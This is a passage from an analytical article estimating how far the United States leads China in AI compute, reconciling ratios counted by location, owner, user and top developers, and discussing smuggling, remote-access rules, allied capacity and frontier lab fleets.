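| Compute by location | 11:1 |
| Compute by user | 8.1:1 |
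| Top five developers in each country | 10:1 (80% interval 6 to 18) |
| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2:1 |

Pilz and Khan see a one in five chance that the true ratio between the top developers is outside their 80% interval of 6 to 18. Both national ratios fall inside that interval, so the uncertainty about the leading developers' compute is larger than the difference between counting by location and counting by user.

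Measuring by memory bandwidth cuts the lead by more than a third, because Chinese developers have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per unit of computing speed as American ones. The H20 probably accounts for much of this difference, because its memory is fast relative to its computing speed.

### Rebuilding the national totals

Pilz and Khan put the compute that Chinese companies use abroad at 670,000 B300e, a third of everything they can use. The ratios then give the other totals:

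Chinese access = 670,000 × 3 = about 2.0 million B300e

Chinese access at home = 2.0 million − 670,000 = about 1.34 million

| Count | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 14.7 million B300e | 1.34 million | 11:1 |
| By user | 16.3 million B300e | 2.0 million | 8.1:1 |

The American totals are the Chinese totals multiplied by the ratios. They are only as precise as the "third," and they assume that foreign companies use almost none of the chips inside China.

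Both countries' totals are higher when compute is counted by user rather than by location. American companies use about 1.5 million B300e more than the United States contains, because they run more chips abroad than foreigners run in America. This raises the American total by about 10%. Chinese companies use 670,000 B300e abroad, which raises China's total by 50%. The ratio of American to Chinese compute therefore falls, even though American companies use more than twice as much foreign compute as Chinese companies do.

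The totals also suggest that Pilz and Khan's B300e is based on 8-bit performance rather than TPP. At 8 bits, one B300e is 2.3 to 2.5 H100e, so China's 1.34 million B300e would be 3.0 to 3.4 million H100e. At the TPP-based rate of 3.8, they would be 5.1 million. The estimates in earlier sections give China about 1.9 million H100e inside its borders at the end of 2025, plus 1.7 to 1.9 million added in 2026, for a total of 3.6 to 3.8 million. Some of the newest chips will not be running by the end of the year, so the number in use should be somewhat lower, which is consistent with the 8-bit conversion but not the TPP-based one.

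At the 8-bit rate, Pilz and Khan's figure for the compute abroad comes to 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e. ChinaTalk's median estimate earlier in 2026 was about 1.03 million, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That estimate comes from a simulation that assigns a range to each known project and then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Nobody knows the right multiplier, so Pilz and Khan's higher figure could reflect growth during the year, a different guess about hidden rentals, or both.

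ChinaTalk also checked its supply estimate for all the compute China can access, 2.8 million H100e, against demand. Nick Corvino, working separately, estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models and reached nearly the same number. The match is encouraging, but it could be partly luck, because the supply estimate alone has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e.

### If Chinese companies lost all foreign access

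The November 2026 rule on remote access raises the question of how the ratio would change if Chinese companies could use only the chips at home. If the American total stays the same:

New ratio = current ratio ÷ (1 − share of Chinese access lost)

If China lost a third of its access, the ratio would rise from 8.1 to 1 to about 12 to 1 (8.1 ÷ (1 − ⅓)). This is slightly higher than the ratio by location because American companies would keep their access to chips abroad.

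The result depends on what happens to the 670,000 B300e.

| Outcome | US users | Chinese users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies keep all of it | 16.3 million B300e | 2.0 million | 8.1:1 |
| They lose half | 16.3 million | 1.7 million | 9.7:1 |
| They lose all of it, and companies from other countries take over | 16.3 million | 1.34 million | 12:1 |
| They lose all of it, and American companies take over | 17.0 million | 1.34 million | 12.7:1 |
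| They lose all of it, but smugglers bring half the chips into China | 16.3 million | 1.7 million | 9.7:1 |

The rule will probably have a smaller effect than the 12 to 1 ratio implies. The bureau can grant licenses, small rentals fall below the threshold, and data centers in the United States remain open to Chinese customers. Chips that Chinese subsidiaries already own abroad are also harder to take away than rented ones.

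The effect of losing access to chips abroad depends partly on what Chinese developers can use them for. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use them for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A reader objected that this delay should not matter much for training. The reader's argument is stronger, because the chips exchange their results inside the data center and the developer in China mainly has to send in data and instructions. Moonshot's reported use of foreign data centers to train Kimi K3 also supports the reader's view. Losing foreign access would therefore reduce China's capacity to train models as well as to serve users.

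### Reconciling 5% with 10%

Epoch AI's count by owner attributes just over 5% of the world's AI compute to Chinese companies, while its count by location puts about 10% in China. Most of the difference comes from chips that the owner count leaves out.

| Chips in China, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' chips in the owner count | about 1.05 million | just over 5% |
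| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | 3.3% |
| Chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei | about 200,000 | 1.0% |
| Total | about 1.9 million | about 9.5% |

Epoch AI counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in its Chinese total, and excludes smuggled ones. Adding its separate smuggling estimate brings China's share to about 8.6%. ChinaTalk's figures for the smaller Chinese chip designers add another percentage point. The remaining half a point is small enough to come from rounding.

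This agreement confirms the smuggling estimate only roughly. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which would put the total share between about 8% and 14%.

The 5% is also for an earlier date, the end of 2025, while the count by location appears to include the first half of 2026, when the world total reached roughly 34 million H100e. Ten percent of that is 3.4 million. If China received half of its estimated 2026 gain by the end of June, it had about 2.8 million H100e, or 8%. That leaves about 600,000 H100e unexplained after matching the dates.

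More smuggling could account for the gap. SemiAnalysis's smuggling estimate works out to 1.2 to 1.8 million H100e, compared with about 900,000 by mid-2026 at Epoch AI's estimated pace. Rounding could also explain some of the gap, because a true share of 9.5% would shrink it by 170,000 H100e. Otherwise, the customs method may be including hardware other than AI accelerators in China's total, or the production estimates may be too low.

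### Why 7 to 1 becomes 11 to 1

The count by location gives a lead of about 7 to 1 in Epoch AI's data and 11 to 1 in Pilz and Khan's projection. Most of that difference comes from growth during 2026, when the United States gained compute much faster than China.

| By location | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered by the end of 2025 | 13.6 million H100e | 1.9 million | 7:1 |
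| Added in 2026 | 29 million | 1.7–1.9 million | 15–17:1 |
| Delivered by the end of 2026 | 42.6 million | 3.6–3.8 million | 11–12:1 |

The 13.6 million figure is the American share, about 68%, of the 20 million H100e sold by then. The result for the end of 2026 is close to Pilz and Khan's 11 to 1. Starting instead from Epoch AI's figure of 10% for China in mid-2026 would lower the lead to between 9 and 10 to 1.

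Readers often confuse a year's additions with the total. The 31 to 1 US lead that IFP projected for 2026, for example, covered only the compute each country would gain that year without exports or smuggling. Even if that projection had come true, the US lead in total compute at the end of 2026 would have been about 15 to 1, assuming the United States gained the same 29 million H100e.

If the additions stayed at 15 to 1 for several years, the ratio of total compute would approach 15 to 1 too. This would happen quickly because the world's compute more than doubles each year, so older chips soon make up a small part of the total.

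Other writers give a ratio without saying what they counted. *America and China*, Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's, which matches Epoch AI's count by location. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses 9 to 1. Readers cannot tell from that ratio alone what Parrack counted, because several calculations produce it. These include the count by owner at the end of 2025 with smuggled chips added to China's side, and the count by location in mid-2026 with every other country added to the American side.

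### Where the allies change the ratio

The ratios so far compare China with the United States alone. How much the allies add depends on how many of the chips in their countries already count as American.

| Count | United States alone | Already included | With allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location, mid-2026 | 7.2:1 | Nothing on allied soil | 7.7:1 to under 9:1 |
| By location, end of 2026 | 11:1 | Nothing on allied soil | 12:1 to under 14:1 |
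| By owner, end of 2025, smuggled chips included | 9.1:1 | American-owned chips in allied countries | about 9.4:1 |
| By user, end of 2026 | 8.1:1 | Chips that American companies use in allied countries | about 8.4:1 |
| Top five developers, end of 2026 | 10:1 | Chips that these developers rent in allied countries | 10:1 |

Including allies makes the most difference when compute is counted by location. The lower figures add Europe's 5% of world compute, which raises the American total by about 7%. The upper limits treat all compute outside the United States and China, 18% of the world total, as allied, although part of it is in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and India.

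The increase is about half as large in the count by owner, because American companies own roughly half of the compute in countries other than the United States and China. That half is already in the American total, so including Europe adds only the other half of its 5%. Even if the United States and its allies owned every chip that isn't Chinese-owned, the ratio would be only 10.6 to 1.

The count of compute by user is the least certain because nobody has published an estimate of how much compute allied companies use. The table assumes that they use half of the compute located in Europe. Adding all allied capacity to the American total by user would count the 15,000 B200s that Tencent rents in Japan on both sides of the ratio.

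The comparison of top developers would change only if a developer from an allied country had more compute than one of the American five. Epoch AI's smallest estimate for an American developer at the end of 2025 is 615,000 H100e, more than twice the projected size of Narvik, one of the largest sites that a company from an allied country owns.

### How much frontier developers use

National totals include chips that have little to do with leading AI models. Epoch AI's dataset on chip users covers the five American developers that probably have the most compute, and gives the compute each used for research, training and running models at the end of 2025. The last column divides each developer's compute by the 16 million H100e that were probably running worldwide.

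| Developer | H100e | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| Total | 6,127,000 | – | 38% |

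If chips take one quarter to start running, the five developers used compute equal to 56% of the running compute located in the United States and 49% of what American companies owned. If chips take two quarters, the shares rise to 75% and 65%.

Much of the rest serves other purposes. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the other half runs recommender systems and other products. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its compute roughly evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems. Some compute also goes to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and work on images, audio and biology.

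The OpenAI estimate is the strongest because the company disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn this into chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia hardware on long contracts, so its fleet should resemble Nvidia's sales over the same years. With about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, a megawatt of IT power runs about 945 H100e:

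1,900 megawatts × 945 = about 1.8 million H100e

The full simulation, which allows for different installation times and rounding in OpenAI's figures, gives a median of 1.74 million. It also includes a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts cover cooling as well as computers, which would lower the estimate. As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 at market rental prices and got 1.64 million.

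Anthropic's figure has a weaker basis. It relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. As a competitor, OpenAI may have had reasons to shade the number. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, although cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain why this share is lower than its share of capacity. Data on individual sites provide some support for the figure. Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, and a site in Mississippi that probably also serves the company held another 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google TPUs.

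Epoch AI also has to decide whether to count compute as a developer's when a cloud company uses it to run the developer's model for the cloud company's own customers. It includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. That would widen OpenAI's lead over Anthropic but would not change the national count, because the cloud companies are American.

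### Top developers against each other

Pilz and Khan's ratio for the top five developers is higher than their ratio for all users, 10 to 1 against 8.1 to 1. This means that the American five use a larger share of their country's compute than the Chinese five do:

American five's share ÷ Chinese five's share = 10 ÷ 8.1 = about 1.2

If the American five still use half of American compute at the end of 2026, they will have about 8.1 million B300e. The Chinese five would then have about 810,000, or 40% of the compute China can access. Across the 80% interval, the Chinese five would have between 450,000 and 1.35 million.

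Chinese developers also have less money to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the Chinese companies could rent more chips, they would have to pay for them from much lower revenue or get the money from investors, parent companies or governments.

Parrack uses a much smaller ratio, about 3.5 to 1, between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. If the American laboratory is OpenAI, which had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, the counterpart would have had about 500,000, or 18% of all the compute ChinaTalk thinks China can use. A company like ByteDance could have had that much, but it is hard to reconcile with a 10 to 1 American lead among the top five developers at the same date, which would leave only about 110,000 H100e for the other four Chinese developers.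 The two ratios are easier to reconcile if the American lead among developers was smaller at the end of 2025 than Pilz and Khan project for the end of 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI expected both to roughly quadruple their compute during 2026, an estimate based partly on outside forecasts that each would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts. OpenAI would then end the year with about 7 million H100e and Anthropic with 4.8 million.

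This growth weakens the common objection that China's government could pool the country's compute behind one project while American companies compete with one another. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100e, 1.6 times OpenAI's total, so pooling would have made a big difference. By the end of 2026, they will have access to 4.6 to 5.0 million H100e on Pilz and Khan's figures, which would be about two thirds of OpenAI's total if OpenAI's compute quadruples over the year. Pooling would also be difficult, because the chips are spread across many sites, run different software and already serve customers.

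Growth at this pace can't continue for long without faster chip production. Epoch AI gives an example in which two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. American developers can therefore raise their lead for a few years by taking a larger share of existing supply, even if the national ratio stops rising.

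### What a ratio means for research and deployment

A tenfold lead in compute does not produce ten times as much progress. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The estimate is close to a square-root rule:

Relative research speed = √(compute ratio), so √3.5 = about 1.9

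By the same square-root rule, a 10 to 1 lead in compute would make research about 3.2 times as fast. But the rule applies to one laboratory using all its compute together. Five competing laboratories repeat some of one another's experiments, so the combined American lead would speed up research by less than that. The rule is also only a rough guess about how research works.

The amount of AI a country can deploy is closer to proportional to its compute. If the two countries' models are equally efficient, nine times as much compute can run about nine times as many copies. Parrack uses this to argue that the United States could slow its research for safety reasons and still deploy far more AI than China. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research. China has 0.5 left for deployment and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

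That figure assumes that the United States in total uses as much compute for research as China. If five American laboratories each matched China's half unit, they would use 2.5 units and the lead in deployment would be 13 to 1. Matching it would also take a large part of a single company's compute. At the end of 2025, half of the chips inside China came to about 950,000 H100e, or 55% of OpenAI's total and 80% of Anthropic's. Parrack says each laboratory would need only a small fraction of its compute, which would be true only if the laboratory had to match one Chinese developer or had grown much larger.

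Deployment also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so 6.2 to 1 is a better guide than 10 to 1 for how much text the top developers on each side can generate. Pilz and Khan's 8.1 to 1, which covers all users, probably overstates the lead in text generation for the same reason.

### Which count suits which question

| Question | Suitable count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute does each country have within its borders? | By location | 11:1 at the end of 2026 |
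| How much do the United States and its allies have on their territory? | By location, allies included | 12:1 to under 14:1 at the end of 2026 |
| Whose companies can decide who rents the chips? | By owner | 15:1 at the end of 2025, or 9:1 with smuggled chips |
| What can each country's companies train and run today? | By user | 8.1:1 at the end of 2026 |
| What if Chinese companies lost all access abroad? | By user, without China's foreign access | about 12:1 |
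| How do the leading developers compare in training capacity? | Top five developers, by speed | 10:1 (6 to 18) at the end of 2026 |
| How much text can the leading developers generate? | Top five developers, by bandwidth | 6.2:1 at the end of 2026 |
| Is the gap growing? | Compute added in a year, by location | 15:1 to 17:1 in 2026 |
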